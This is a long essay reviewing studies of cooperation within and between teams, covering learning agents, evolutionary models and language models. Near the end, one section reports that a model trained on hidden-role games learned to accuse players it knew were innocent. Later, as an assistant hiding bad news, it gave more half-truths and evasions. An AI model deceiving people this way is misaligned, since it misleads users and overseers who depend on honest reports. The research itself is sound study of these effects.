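A later experiment counts against the possibility that the agents couldn't detect the loss from helping a stranger. The loss may have been hard to detect in a team of six, where it is only a sixth of a unit and an agent's reward also depends on what its five teammates did. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), each agent had a single teammate, which it met only about 3% of the time. Helping a stranger then lowered the agent's reward by half a unit, yet the agents cooperated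 widely. They had even come to expect a clearly higher reward from cooperating with strangers than from defecting, although defecting gives the higher reward in any single meeting.

Each agent used one network for all its partners, so training that made it more cooperative with teammates may also have made it more cooperative with strangers. Replacing the network with a table that has a separate entry for each team would test this. If agents with such a table defected on strangers, the original agents' cooperation with strangers would be a side effect of how networks generalise, not a sign that they gave any weight to strangers' rewards.

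Whatever the cause, the worst the agents did to strangers was withhold help. The game gave them no way to give up reward in order to harm a stranger, so it can show disregard for outsiders but not hostility.

### Dividing the work in Cleanup

The researchers also tried teams in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning instead of picking. They trained six agents as individuals, as three pairs, as two teams of three and as one team of six, and ran each version eight times.

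Individual agents mostly left the cleaning to others. In one typical run, a single agent cleaned while five picked apples. The team of six did much better, but usually ended up with four cleaners and only two pickers. The pairs and the teams of three tended to settle on two cleaners and four pickers, the most productive division, and earned more than the team of six. The teams had no opponents, so competition can't have produced this division of labour.

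In two of the pairs, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples. In the third, both agents picked apples and benefited from the other pairs' cleaning. Inequality was therefore higher among the pairs than between the two teams of three, though lower than among individuals. The third pair showed a mild form of out-group disregard because neither member got any reward when an agent outside the pair ate. The agents could tag one another, but they rarely did.

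### Credo

So far, an agent's reward has been entirely its team's. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, let it depend on three things at once: the agent's own earnings, its team's average and the average of the whole population. They call the three weights the agent's "credo". If the weights are ψ, φ and ω, which add up to 1, the reward is

ψ × own earnings + φ × team average + ω × population average.

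This extends the idea of team spirit in Dota 2. But the weights in a credo are never negative, so agents do not gain from each other's losses the way OpenAI Five's heroes do.

In Cleanup, the researchers divided six agents into three pairs and tested 21 mixtures. The table shows what an apple is worth to an agent, depending on who eats it, for six of them:

| Weight on self, team, everyone | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Stranger's apple | Average reward per agent |
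|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | lowest of all |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | among the five highest |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 306 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230 |

Agents with any of the five best mixtures earned at least 30% more than agents with full common interest, which is the last row of the table. Four of these mixtures put most of the weight on the team. The fifth put most of it on everyone and a little on the agent itself.

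Full common interest did worse because the agents got stuck in a poor division of labour. Four cleaned and two picked, though all would have had more if two of the cleaners had switched to picking. Each agent received a sixth of every apple, so a cleaner gained no more from an apple it picked itself than from one picked by another agent. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own earnings, its own apple was worth 2.5 times as much to it as another agent's, and two more agents took up picking. The agents still gained enough from each other's apples for two of them to keep cleaning.

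When the agents fully shared their interests, each would have gained by moving to the better arrangement, so they failed because they didn't coordinate, not because their own good conflicted with the group's. A little selfishness helped the agents find out what the group needed.

The dilemma returned when agents put too much weight on their own reward. When each agent gave a weight of 0.6 to its team's reward and 0.4 to its own, only one pair reliably divided the work. In another pair, the agent that might have become a cleaner kept going off to pick apples, which left too few cleaners to supply the pickers.

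The researchers found a similar limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 25 agents in five teams of five. Suppose helping costs 1 and brings the partner 5, and an agent gives a weight of 0.2 to its own reward and 0.8 to its team's average reward. Helping a teammate then raises the agent's reward by 0.44 (−0.2 + 0.8 × 4/5). If the 0.8 goes to everyone's average reward instead, helping lowers the agent's reward by 0.07 (−0.2 + 0.8 × 4/25), because the net gain of 4 is averaged over 25 agents rather than five. This may be why slightly selfish agents cooperated more when the rest of their concern went to a small team than to the whole population.

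When helping cost 3 instead of 1, slightly selfish agents no longer gained from helping even a teammate, and cooperation fell. Agents whose reward depended only on their team's results cooperated widely in five of the nine combinations of cost and matching tested, although helping strangers lowered their reward in all nine. When helping cost 1 and a partner was equally likely to come from any of the five teams, almost all of these agents helped strangers.

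### Why small teams can learn more than large ones

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* explains these results by two opposite effects of team size. The first helps agents recognise useful work that brings no immediate reward, such as cleaning. When a cleaner's teammate eats an apple, the cleaner receives some of the reward while it works, so it learns to clean more often.

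A cleaner on a larger team is rewarded more often for what its teammates collect. If each teammate collects a reward a quarter of the time, the cleaner is rewarded during 25% of its steps with one teammate, 68% with four, and 92% with nine.

The second effect works against large teams, and is the credit assignment problem that led OpenAI to begin with a low team spirit. The bigger the team, the less any one agent's actions change the average reward. An agent in a team of ten is rewarded nearly all the time, so it can't easily tell whether cleaning, picking or standing still led to the reward.

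The paper tests both effects with a single team at a time, so most of its experiments had no other team. In the simplest experiment, an agent had to visit one place to make a reward available at another. A lone agent earned 25% of the highest possible reward, and a pair earned 67%. Larger teams fell further short of their maximum. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two cleaned the same stretch of river, so the third cleaner added little. In a game of gathering food and water, a lone agent never learned that it needed both. Teams of two to four divided the two jobs, and larger teams got in one another's way.

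Team size also mattered in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Radke and colleagues put all 30 agents in one team, the agents acted almost at random and earned about 2 each, half of what they would have earned by fully cooperating. This conflicts with the earlier paper, in which a population of 30 with one common interest earned about as much as the best smaller teams at the same cost and benefit. The later paper doesn't discuss the difference.

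### Agents that choose their own credo

The designers had fixed the weights in all these experiments, but Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let each agent adjust its own. Every 96 episodes, a second learning program inside the agent could move 0.2 of its weight from one group to another, and the program's reward depended on how much the agent then earned. All six agents in Cleanup began with full common interest, the setting that had led to too many cleaners.

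By the end of training, the agents earned an average of 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed at full common interest. In one run, three agents cleaned and three picked at first. One cleaner then gave more weight to itself and its team, and later switched to picking, leaving two cleaners and four pickers, which was a better division. Agents that gave weight only to their own pair from the start still earned more, but their earnings were less equal.

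The sharing rule may have helped sustain this arrangement. Each agent put part of its earnings into a common pool according to the weight it placed on everyone, and drew from the pool in proportion to that weight, so an agent that shared nothing received nothing from it. But if all agents have equal weights, a picker contributes more than it draws out, which gives it a reason to share less. Cleaners would then have less reason to clean. The results come from four short trials, which is too little to tell whether cooperation would survive if pickers kept reducing their share.

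### Is a rival necessary?

These experiments show that learning agents can cooperate within teams without a rival. The teams had nothing to win from one another, and some were the only team present. People also gave more when they had to beat a random number than when they had no goal, so a rival isn't the only thing that can raise human cooperation either.

But cooperation within these teams seldom required sacrifice, because a shared reward removes the conflict between an agent's interest and its team's. The closest cases were agents whose rewards gave substantial weight to their own earnings. They cooperated less as that weight rose, and a rival team might make a difference in these cases.

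None of these studies tested whether competing with another team would help agents cooperate. A test could use the Cleanup pairs whose agents put a weight of 0.4 on their own rewards, most of which failed to divide the work, and give each pair a bonus for collecting more apples than another pair. A second group of pairs would get the same bonus for beating a number drawn from earlier runs. If only the pairs with a live rival learned to share the cleaning, the rival would have had an effect beyond that of the bonus. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers a similar kind of control for studying free riding within a group, because the benchmark keeps a game's payoffs fixed while varying how far agents share rewards.

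How agents treated strangers is more relevant to the second half of the theory. Teams that did not compete sometimes withheld help from strangers and sometimes gave it freely, depending on how much good the help did. Agents can therefore favor their own team without any contest, because they share rewards with some partners and not with others. The studies had no competing teams, so they can't show whether a contest would have made that bias worse.

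These studies also leave open where concern for the group comes from. Choi and Bowles tried to explain how people could have come to care about their group, whereas Radke and his co-authors wrote that concern into their agents' reward. Even the agents that tuned their own credo started with a reward that counted everyone equally. War might still have been one way for such concern to evolve, but agents that already have it can act on it without an enemy.

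## Language-model teams in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament

Radke's agents cooperated without a rival because their designers gave each agent a share of the others' rewards. People don't usually share rewards this way, and some theorists doubt that a rival group can make up for that. Efferson and colleagues argue that competition between groups reliably supports cooperation only when members of a group also interact repeatedly with one another. They call the result "super-additive cooperation".

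Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether competition between teams increases cooperation among language models. Two of their three models cooperated most when they had both teammates and rivals. This seems to fit the theory, but the tournament changed the agents' goals and opponents along with the rivalry, so rivalry alone may not explain the result.

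### Why repetition and rivalry fail alone

Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 individuals who play a game in pairs. Each player starts with one unit. The first player can give any part of it to the second, and the simulation doubles the gift. The second can then give the first any part of her own unit, and the simulation doubles that too. Each finishes with 2 units if both give everything and 1 if both keep everything. In a single meeting, the second player always does better by giving nothing.

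Individuals inherit a strategy, which sets how much they give at the start and how they respond to a partner's last gift. An "escalator" gives more than it just received, up to the whole unit. A "de-escalator" gives less, so two de-escalators soon give nothing.

Escalators spread at first in the simulation, even when everyone began as selfish. This was as expected, since generous partners who meet repeatedly answer each other in kind. Escalators then lost out to ambiguous reciprocity, Efferson and colleagues' term for answering small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Suppose an ambiguous player gives a quarter of a unit in response to nothing and three quarters in response to a full unit. If she meets someone who always matches the last gift, gifts that start at 1 fall to 0.75, then 0.625, and settle at 0.5. Each player then earns 1.5 per round instead of 2.

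Some escalators can resist ambiguous newcomers and others can't. Both kinds behave the same as long as everyone gives everything, so natural selection does little to preserve the resistant kind, and random changes soon leave the population vulnerable. Ambiguous players then invade, de-escalators replace them, and giving collapses. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 or quadrupling the gifts instead of doubling them made little difference. Cooperation lasted only if the simulation excluded ambiguous strategies entirely. Efferson and colleagues see no biological reason to exclude them, since an ambiguous player only has to remember one gift.

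In the version with group competition alone, each individual plays once with a member of its own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group. The two groups may then compete, with the richer one more likely to win and replace the other. Cooperation within groups evolved only when three conditions held together:

- People moved between groups before playing, so that the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed.
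- The richer group won almost every time.
- Only eight of the 24 members moved in each generation, instead of 16.

When any of the three was missing, competition did not favour generous groups, because the groups were too alike or winning depended too little on cooperation. A cooperative group can also end up competing with its own offshoots, which are just as cooperative.

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war produced altruism without repeated interactions, but victory depended directly on the number of altruists willing to fight. In Efferson and colleagues' model, more people move between groups, and generosity helps a group win only by making it richer.

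When individuals met their own group repeatedly and the groups also competed, generous escalators often spread and stayed. Repeated meetings made generosity profitable, and competition removed groups in which ambiguous players had begun to undermine it. This happened even though only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. Repeated meetings and group competition together did not always produce high cooperation, but they did so under many more conditions than either did alone. Efferson and colleagues checked 936 combinations of assumptions, simulating 50 populations for each.

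Individuals stayed stingy toward outsiders, giving them little at the start and answering their gifts with smaller ones. In the simulations without group competition, individuals became just as stingy toward members of their own group. Competition therefore made them more generous to insiders but no less generous to outsiders, although Efferson, in a University of Zurich press release, describes it as promoting "uncooperative behavior with outsiders". The players could not take anything from one another, so the model doesn't show whether competition would lead to harm.

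### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had people from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, play the same game. The groups' territories were about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each player had five kina, about half a high daily wage for informal work there. Partners played together only once and anonymously, and each knew only which group the other belonged to.

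The second player said how much she would return for each possible gift, from zero to five kina, before the experimenter revealed the actual gift. This showed how she would respond to both stingy and generous gifts, not only to the one she got.

First players gave much more to partners from their own group than to outsiders, and the odds of a larger gift were about 6.3 times as high with an insider. On average, second players gave insiders more than they had received from them and gave outsiders less. The odds of a larger return were about 4.7 times as high with an insider. Only the combined version of the model regularly produces escalation toward insiders and de-escalation toward outsiders.

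The experiment compared insiders with outsiders but didn't vary how often people met or whether their groups competed, so only the model links the players' behaviour to a history of competition. A simpler explanation is that people expect their own group to return kindness. Efferson and colleagues would reply that repeated dealings could not have sustained such expectations over evolutionary time unless groups also competed. The strength of that argument depends on their case that ambiguous strategies really arise. The samples were also small, with 34 to 37 people in each combination of role and partner.

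### Six agents in two teams

Tonini and Galke used three freely available models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b, which are small enough to play many games. Each tournament had six players, all copies of the same model. They played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma matches, and a player could leave a match early to move on to the next opponent. No player had enough rounds to play every match to its full length. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. The instructions called the two moves "action a" and "action b" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the models would not react to the words themselves.

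The tournament came in three versions, and Tonini and Galke ran each of them five times with each model.

| Version | Who plays whom | Matches | Goal in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Everyone plays everyone, with no teams | 15 | Have the highest personal score |
| Group competition | Two teams of three, rivals only | 9 | Have the highest group score |
| Both | Two teams of three, teammates and rivals | 15 | Have the highest group and personal score |

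The next table shows how often the agents cooperated, over all moves and on the first move of a match.

| Model | Moves counted | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | all | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi4 | first | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | all | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | first | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Cogito | all | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito | first | 61% | 71% | 65% |

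Phi4 cooperated about twice as often in the combined version as under repeated play alone, and Qwen3 about 1.5 times as often. Cogito cooperated most when it faced only rivals. In the combined version, all three models cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, with the widest gap for Phi4 and the narrowest for Cogito.

Tonini and Galke conclude that competition with an outside group can make agents more cooperative, as in Efferson and colleagues' theory. They suspect that Cogito behaved differently because it understood the game less well. When they asked the models after each match about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent's behaviour, Cogito gave the fewest correct answers. Their explanation may be right, but they tested only three models, and many other things could explain why Cogito was the exception. For example, Tonini and Galke note that its makers trained it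 by an unusual method.

The figures are less certain than they look. The paper's 95% interval for Phi4's first moves in the combined version, 35 to 51%, is as wide as it would be if all 150 first moves were independent. But the players in a tournament were copies of one model, and each carried its plans from match to match, so their moves probably weren't independent. With five tournaments per version, the real uncertainty is larger. Even the published intervals for first moves overlap slightly between the combined version and the others.

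### Which matches the averages include

The version with group competition has no matches between teammates, so Phi4's 13% measures only how it treated rivals. The combined version adds six matches between teammates to the nine between rivals. Its average could therefore rise because agents cooperate more with teammates than with rivals, even if no agent became more cooperative toward either.

If Phi4 treated rivals the same way in both versions and all matches lasted equally long, an average of 43% would mean that it cooperated with teammates about 88% of the time. The same calculation gives about 46% for Qwen3. These figures are rough because agents could leave matches early, but they show how much the mix of partners alone can change the average.

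In the model by Efferson and colleagues that inspired this design, individuals under group competition still play a teammate, but only once. Tonini and Galke's agents play no teammates under group competition, and their matches with rivals last many rounds. Their group competition version therefore includes repetition, and no version shows how rivalry affects teammates who meet only once.

The tournament also tests a weaker claim than super-additivity. Tonini and Galke ask whether the combined version produces more cooperation than either of the others, whereas Efferson and colleagues compare it with the sum of the two. Phi4's 43% cooperation in the combined version is more than the sum of its rates in the other two (21% and 13%), but Qwen3's 32% is well below its sum (22% and 23%). This comparison is rough because no version leaves out both repetition and rivalry to serve as a baseline.

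The most useful comparison in the paper may be between repeated play and group competition. In both, a player gains points by defecting. Against a rival, those points also count toward the group's score, so the same moves serve the player and the group. The main difference is whether opponents belong to a rival team or to no team. Phi4 cooperated less with rivals than with unaffiliated opponents (13% against 21%), Qwen3 treated them alike, and Cogito cooperated more with rivals (59% against 50%). If labelling an opponent as a rival makes language models less cooperative, the effect isn't consistent even across three models of similar size.

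### What the instructions asked for

The agents' goal also changed from one version to the next, and this may explain most of the rise. The instructions gave these points for each round:

| What the two players do | Points for the player | Points for the other | Points for the team, if they are teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
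| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that wants the most points for itself should defect in a single round, but one that wants the most points for its team should always cooperate with a teammate. Cooperating earns the team 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. The group goal therefore removes the dilemma between teammates, much as a shared reward does for learning agents, and it would do so even if there were no other team.

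In the combined version, the agents had both goals, and the instructions didn't say how to weigh them. An agent that simply added its own points to its team's would count 9 for mutual cooperation and 10 for defecting on a cooperating teammate, so it would still have a small incentive to defect. Over a long match, though, two such teammates would do best by always cooperating, since taking turns to defect would bring each an average of only 7.5.

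An agent that always cooperated with teammates and never with rivals would cooperate in six of 15 matches, or 40% of the time if the matches were equally long. Phi4 cooperated 43% of the time, close to what one would expect from an agent that simply followed the group goal. Qwen3 cooperated 32% of the time and seems to have followed the goal only in part. Cogito cooperated 55% of the time, which must include a good deal of cooperation with rivals.

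The personal goal in the repeated-play version wasn't neutral either. The instructions told each agent to have the highest score, which made every other player a competitor. An agent that cooperates while its opponent defects falls five points behind in a single round. Introducing teams therefore added a rival group and also turned two of each player's five competitors into allies.

The paper's table of points differs from the instructions. In the table, a player gets −1 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 instead of 1 when both defect. A sample of the record shown to the agents gives a score of 0 to a player whose opponent defected, which matches the instructions. The discrepancy changes little because, under either set of points, defecting earns a player 2 more points than cooperating does against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, and a team does best if its members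 cooperate with one another.

### Cooperation with an unknown opponent

These objections may not apply to first moves, because the instructions for the first round described the opponent only as "unknown", from an unknown group. Phi4 and Qwen3 still cooperated 12 to 14 percentage points more often on the first move in the combined version. Tonini and Galke compare this to people's willingness to help strangers they will never meet again.

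But an agent that knows the layout of the tournament can still guess whether an unknown opponent is a teammate. In the combined version, two of a player's five opponents are teammates, so the chance is 40%. In the version with group competition, every opponent is a rival. An agent that cares about its team's points therefore has more reason to risk cooperating in the combined version.

Suppose that opponents cooperate on the first move with probability p. Cooperating instead of defecting gains the team 3 − 2p points, on average, if the opponent is a teammate, and loses it 1 + p points if the opponent is a rival. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives a net gain of

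0.6 − 1.4p,

which is positive when p is below about 43%. The two models' actual rates were 43% and 39%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculation looks at one round and leaves out the personal goal. It does show that agents following their instructions could cooperate this often with strangers without any general goodwill toward them.

The players in Papua New Guinea also played only one round, whereas a tournament match could last many, so cooperating on the first move may bring gains later if the opponent responds in kind.

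A cleaner test would keep the personal goal throughout and have the same three teammates play one another with and without a second team. Stringhi and his colleagues came close to this in an experiment with pairs of people in Nice. A further test with language models could give the group goal to a team with no rival, to measure the effect of the goal alone.

Tonini and Galke also did not train the models. The weights, the numbers that determine a model's responses, stayed fixed, and only the instructions, the record of past games and the agents' own plans changed. The tournament therefore shows how models already trained on human writing respond to a description of teams. That writing contains many examples of loyalty to teammates and hostility to rivals, and a model could reproduce the pattern without any pressure to win. Tonini and Galke acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter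 a model's behaviour considerably and that larger models may act differently.

### Larger models

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the tournament with larger models, so the nearest evidence is how they behave without teams. In an early study cited by Tonini and Galke, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cooperated in 65% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, nearly twice as often as people. *CoopEval*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper comparing ways to promote cooperation among language models, reports that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, with or without extra reasoning before each move. It also cites work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less.

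Larger models might therefore start from a lower level of cooperation than Qwen3 or Phi4, which would leave more room for rivalry to increase it. They might also follow a group goal more exactly, cooperating with every teammate and no rival. That would widen the gap between how they treat teammates and rivals, but for a reason that has little to do with competition.

Language models don't automatically obey a group goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, also presented in 2026, tested eight widely used models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others and were instructed to help. The more capable models were not reliably more helpful. The rise in Tonini and Galke's combined version is therefore not trivial, since a model that understands what its team needs may still fail to provide it.

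### Language models trained in team contests

Researchers have recently begun to train language models on team games, which comes closer to the soccer and Dota 2 experiments. He, Li and colleagues (2026) used hidden-role games in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves who know each other play against four villagers who don't know who the werewolves are. The werewolves kill a player each night, and the survivors discuss and vote to remove someone each day. One villager, the Seer, can check one player's identity each night.

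He and colleagues first had a small model, Qwen3-4B, imitate the moves stronger models made in games they won. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the result of the game as its main reward. The model being trained controlled one player, fixed copies of the earlier version played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side. Each starting position came up eight times, so that the program could reward the model for doing better than it usually did from that position.

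| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, in the three games used for training | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Games won, in three other games | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Majority side's votes that hit a hidden opponent, training games | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| Hidden side's speeches that accuse someone it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Hidden side's speeches that state something it knows to be false | 20% | 13% | 8% |

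Teamwork improved during reinforcement learning. The share of voting rounds in which all the villagers voted alike rose from 35% to 64%, and Seers told the others what they had learned in 63% of cases, up from 35%. Speaking up makes a Seer an obvious target for the werewolves, but the model's reward depends on whether its side wins, not on whether its player survives, so a Seer's death does not in itself reduce the reward. These games pose problems of coordination and detection, not a social dilemma within the team.

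A reward for winning doesn't always produce this much improvement. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models in six such games and rewarded a player only if its side won. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but finished near 0.38. When the only reward comes at the end of a long conversation, it is hard to tell which remark or vote helped, which is the credit assignment problem again. The model trained by He and colleagues may have learned more steadily because it had already imitated winning play and repeated each starting position.

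Zhang and colleagues got better results when they rewarded particular skills. They trained a model, without an opponent, to work out which side each player was on from written records of Avalon, another game of hidden roles. Its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Their fuller method trains all the players on one side together and rewards them for reading and influencing others, using victory only to check the results. Models can therefore learn the skills that team games need without a contest, and on this evidence a contest isn't the most dependable way to teach them.

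The model trained by He and colleagues also became more likely to harm outsiders. By the end of a longer training run, 40% of its speeches when it played on the hidden side accused a player it knew to be innocent. Outright falsehoods became rarer over the same period, probably because other players could check them. The rules reward the hidden side for getting innocent players removed, so the accusations help it win, as killing enemy heroes did in Dota 2.

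Against an opponent the model had never met in training, its win rate rose from 41% to 57% on the majority side but stayed at 37.5% on the hidden side. The model seems to have learned general ways of working with teammates, but ways of deceiving that suited one particular opponent.

Some of the deception did appear outside the games. He and colleagues tested the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Between the end of imitation training and the end of the longer run, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while half-truths and evasions rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers hardly changed. All the training involved an opposing side, and He and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained on team games without opponents. The change could therefore come from rivalry, from rules that reward concealment, or from practice at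 avoiding statements that others can disprove.

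## How agents treat outsiders when no rival team is present

Tonini and Galke's language models cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, but the two teams were competing for points. People favour their own group even when they have nothing to win from another, as the residents of the two Colombian communities did. If artificial agents do the same, rivalry can't be the only source of the bias, and some of its apparent effect may come from dividing agents into groups.

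### Learners that can't tell outsiders apart

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 agents, each of which repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same ten neighbours. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. The program assigns agents to two groups at random. The groups do not compete, and they have no effect on the payoffs. There is also no selection, because the program replaces about 1% of agents each round with newcomers who know nothing, regardless of the old agents' payoffs.

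An agent keeps two estimates about each neighbour. One, p, is the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent does, and the other, q, is the chance that it cooperates when the agent defects. The agent cooperates if

3p − 1 > 3q,

which means that its own cooperation must seem to raise the chance of the neighbour's by more than a third. The two players move at the same time, so neither can really respond to the other within a round. But neighbours adjust to each other over many rounds, and the agent treats this slow adjustment as an effect of its latest move.

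Both estimates start at ½, so at first everyone defects. Once a neighbour has answered five of an agent's defections with defection, q falls to 1/7. The gap between p and q is then just over a third, and the agent tries cooperating. Its neighbours learn the same thing, and cooperation settles at about 84% for insiders and outsiders alike.

Montrey and Shultz then made one change, giving agents a bias that psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. People with this bias see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. The biased agents still kept separate estimates for each neighbour from their own group, but only one pair of estimates for all their neighbours from the other group.

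The bias helps outsiders at first. An agent with five neighbours from the other group can have five failed defections in one round, so it starts cooperating with them sooner than with insiders. But this cooperation soon breaks down. Suppose that three of the five outsiders always answer cooperation with cooperation and the other two never do, and that all five would cooperate 30% of the time if the agent defected. An agent that tracked them separately would keep cooperating with the three. An agent that lumps them together estimates p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, and because the gap is less than a third, it defects on all five. The three cooperative neighbours did nothing to provoke this. Since they also lump the agent's group together, they become less willing to cooperate with every member of that group, whereas a defection by an insider affects only how they treat that insider.

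Cooperation with outsiders recovered when cooperating brought a larger benefit or when there were more groups. If every neighbour belongs to a different group, treating a group as one person is the same as tracking each person separately. Having fewer neighbours helped when there were 20 groups but made little difference when there were two, even when each agent had only three neighbours.

In Böhm and colleagues' terms, these agents give weight only to their own payoffs, not to those of insiders or outsiders. They cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them. An observer who saw only how often they cooperated could mistake this for loyalty. Both the outsiders and the agents who shut them out lose the benefits of cooperation, and nobody gains from the division.

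Montrey and Shultz offer the model as an alternative to explanations based on conflict between groups, including Choi and Bowles's. It shows that favouritism can arise without conflict, but they built in the tendency to see outsiders as alike, and the simulation can't explain where people got it. Conflict might well strengthen that tendency.

### Alliances among learners with uncertain loyalties

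The groups in that model are only labels, and agents can't choose whom to side with. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) of OpenAI trained agents that had to find their own allies. In each training game, the program randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared rewards to varying degrees. For instance, an agent might draw a weight of 0.9 for itself and 0.6 for a partner. The program then scaled the weights to add up to 1, so the agent's reward would be 60% of its own points plus 40% of its partner's.

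The agents saw these weights only through random noise, in amounts that differed between agents. One agent might know that it shared interests with another, while the second agent was very unsure of this. An agent that can't tell whether another shares its interests has to judge by what the other does, and Baker hoped that this would teach agents to respond to one another's behaviour. In the tests, each agent received only its own reward and knew this.

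Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to always defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Baker's agents instead cooperated with copies of themselves and defected much more against a program that always defected. When three agents took turns playing in pairs and watched one another's games, they also tended to defect against an agent they had seen defect but had not yet played against.

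Teams appeared in a game called Prisoner's Buddy, in which five agents each choose a partner or sit out the round. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 apiece. If an agent chooses one that doesn't choose it back, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. If Alice and Bob are partners, Alice can earn 3 in a round by switching to Eve, as long as Eve switches to Alice in the same round and Bob still chooses Alice, in which case Bob loses 2.

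Agents with purely selfish training formed no teams and earned 0 on average. Baker's agents paired up, and their partnerships often lasted nearly the whole game, especially when training had included more uncertainty. Five agents can form at most two pairs, so at least one is always left without a partner. That agent can safely earn nothing by sitting out, or lose points by pursuing agents that already have partners. Baker reports the average reward of all five, which doesn't show how the unpaired agent fared.

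What happens to the excluded agent is clearer in Oasis, a simulated world with three agents and only enough food for two. The agents must eat to stay alive and can attack one another. Each agent earns a point for every step it survives and receives a large penalty when it dies, then returns at the edge of the area 100 steps later.

Selfishly trained agents died often, and their deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Baker's agents died less and earned more, but when training had included the most uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had formed an alliance and learned to keep this outsider away from the food.

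Baker used only positive weights in these experiments, so no agent was rewarded for another's loss. In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI's designers rewarded agents for their enemies' losses. The two allies in Oasis attacked the third agent because it was eating food they needed, so they were disregarding an outsider's interests rather than making a sacrifice to hurt it.

Agents in Oasis competed because food was scarce, even though no rival team was present at the start. One agent became an outsider only when the other two formed an alliance. Selfish agents faced the same shortage but didn't form stable alliances, so competition for food wasn't enough to produce cooperation. The difference was the training, which also led agents to cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest, where a group can prosper without excluding anyone.

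Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. Agents needed millions of games to learn to form alliances, and two agents that trained as a fixed team controlled the food more reliably.

### Labels and memories in language models

Language models have read about groups in human writing, so they don't need millions of games to learn what a group is. The question is how much a group label alone affects their behavior. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and shuffled the names for each new society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider. The groups had no contest or prize. Afterwards, Chen gave each agent separate decisions with parts of this setting removed, to see which part produced the bias toward their own group.

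The favouritism score is the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider. A score of 10 means the insider got everything, and a negative score means the outsider got more.

Chen first showed agents the labels without any history. In one version, an agent had to give away all ten points, as in earlier experiments of this kind with language models. Chen reports that the label had an effect of 6 to 9 points, but that range describes the more biased models. Seven of the fifteen OpenAI models showed an effect of 6 or more, and one, GPT-6 Astra, always split the points equally. In the other version, an agent could keep points for itself, and the typical effect among the twelve models with a clear bias fell from about 6 points to about 2.

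This drop looks larger than it is. An agent that keeps some of its points has fewer to divide, so the gap between insider and outsider shrinks even if the agent is just as biased. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four of its ten points and gave the insider about 2.6 more than the outsider. Chen describes the remaining six as divided almost evenly, but that gap means the insider got about 4.3 and the outsider 1.7, a split of 72% to 28%. When giving was free, the same model gave the insider 6.2 points more than the outsider, a split of about 81% to 19%.

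The agents' history with one another mattered more when they had to give from their own points. After ten rounds together, 11 of the 15 models favoured their own group by a further 3.5 to 8 points, and the effect grew with the number of rounds until it levelled off. The bias extended to newcomers whom the agents knew only by their label. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history and less than 3 with one, so some of the wider gap must come from their giving away more points.

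### What the agents had watched

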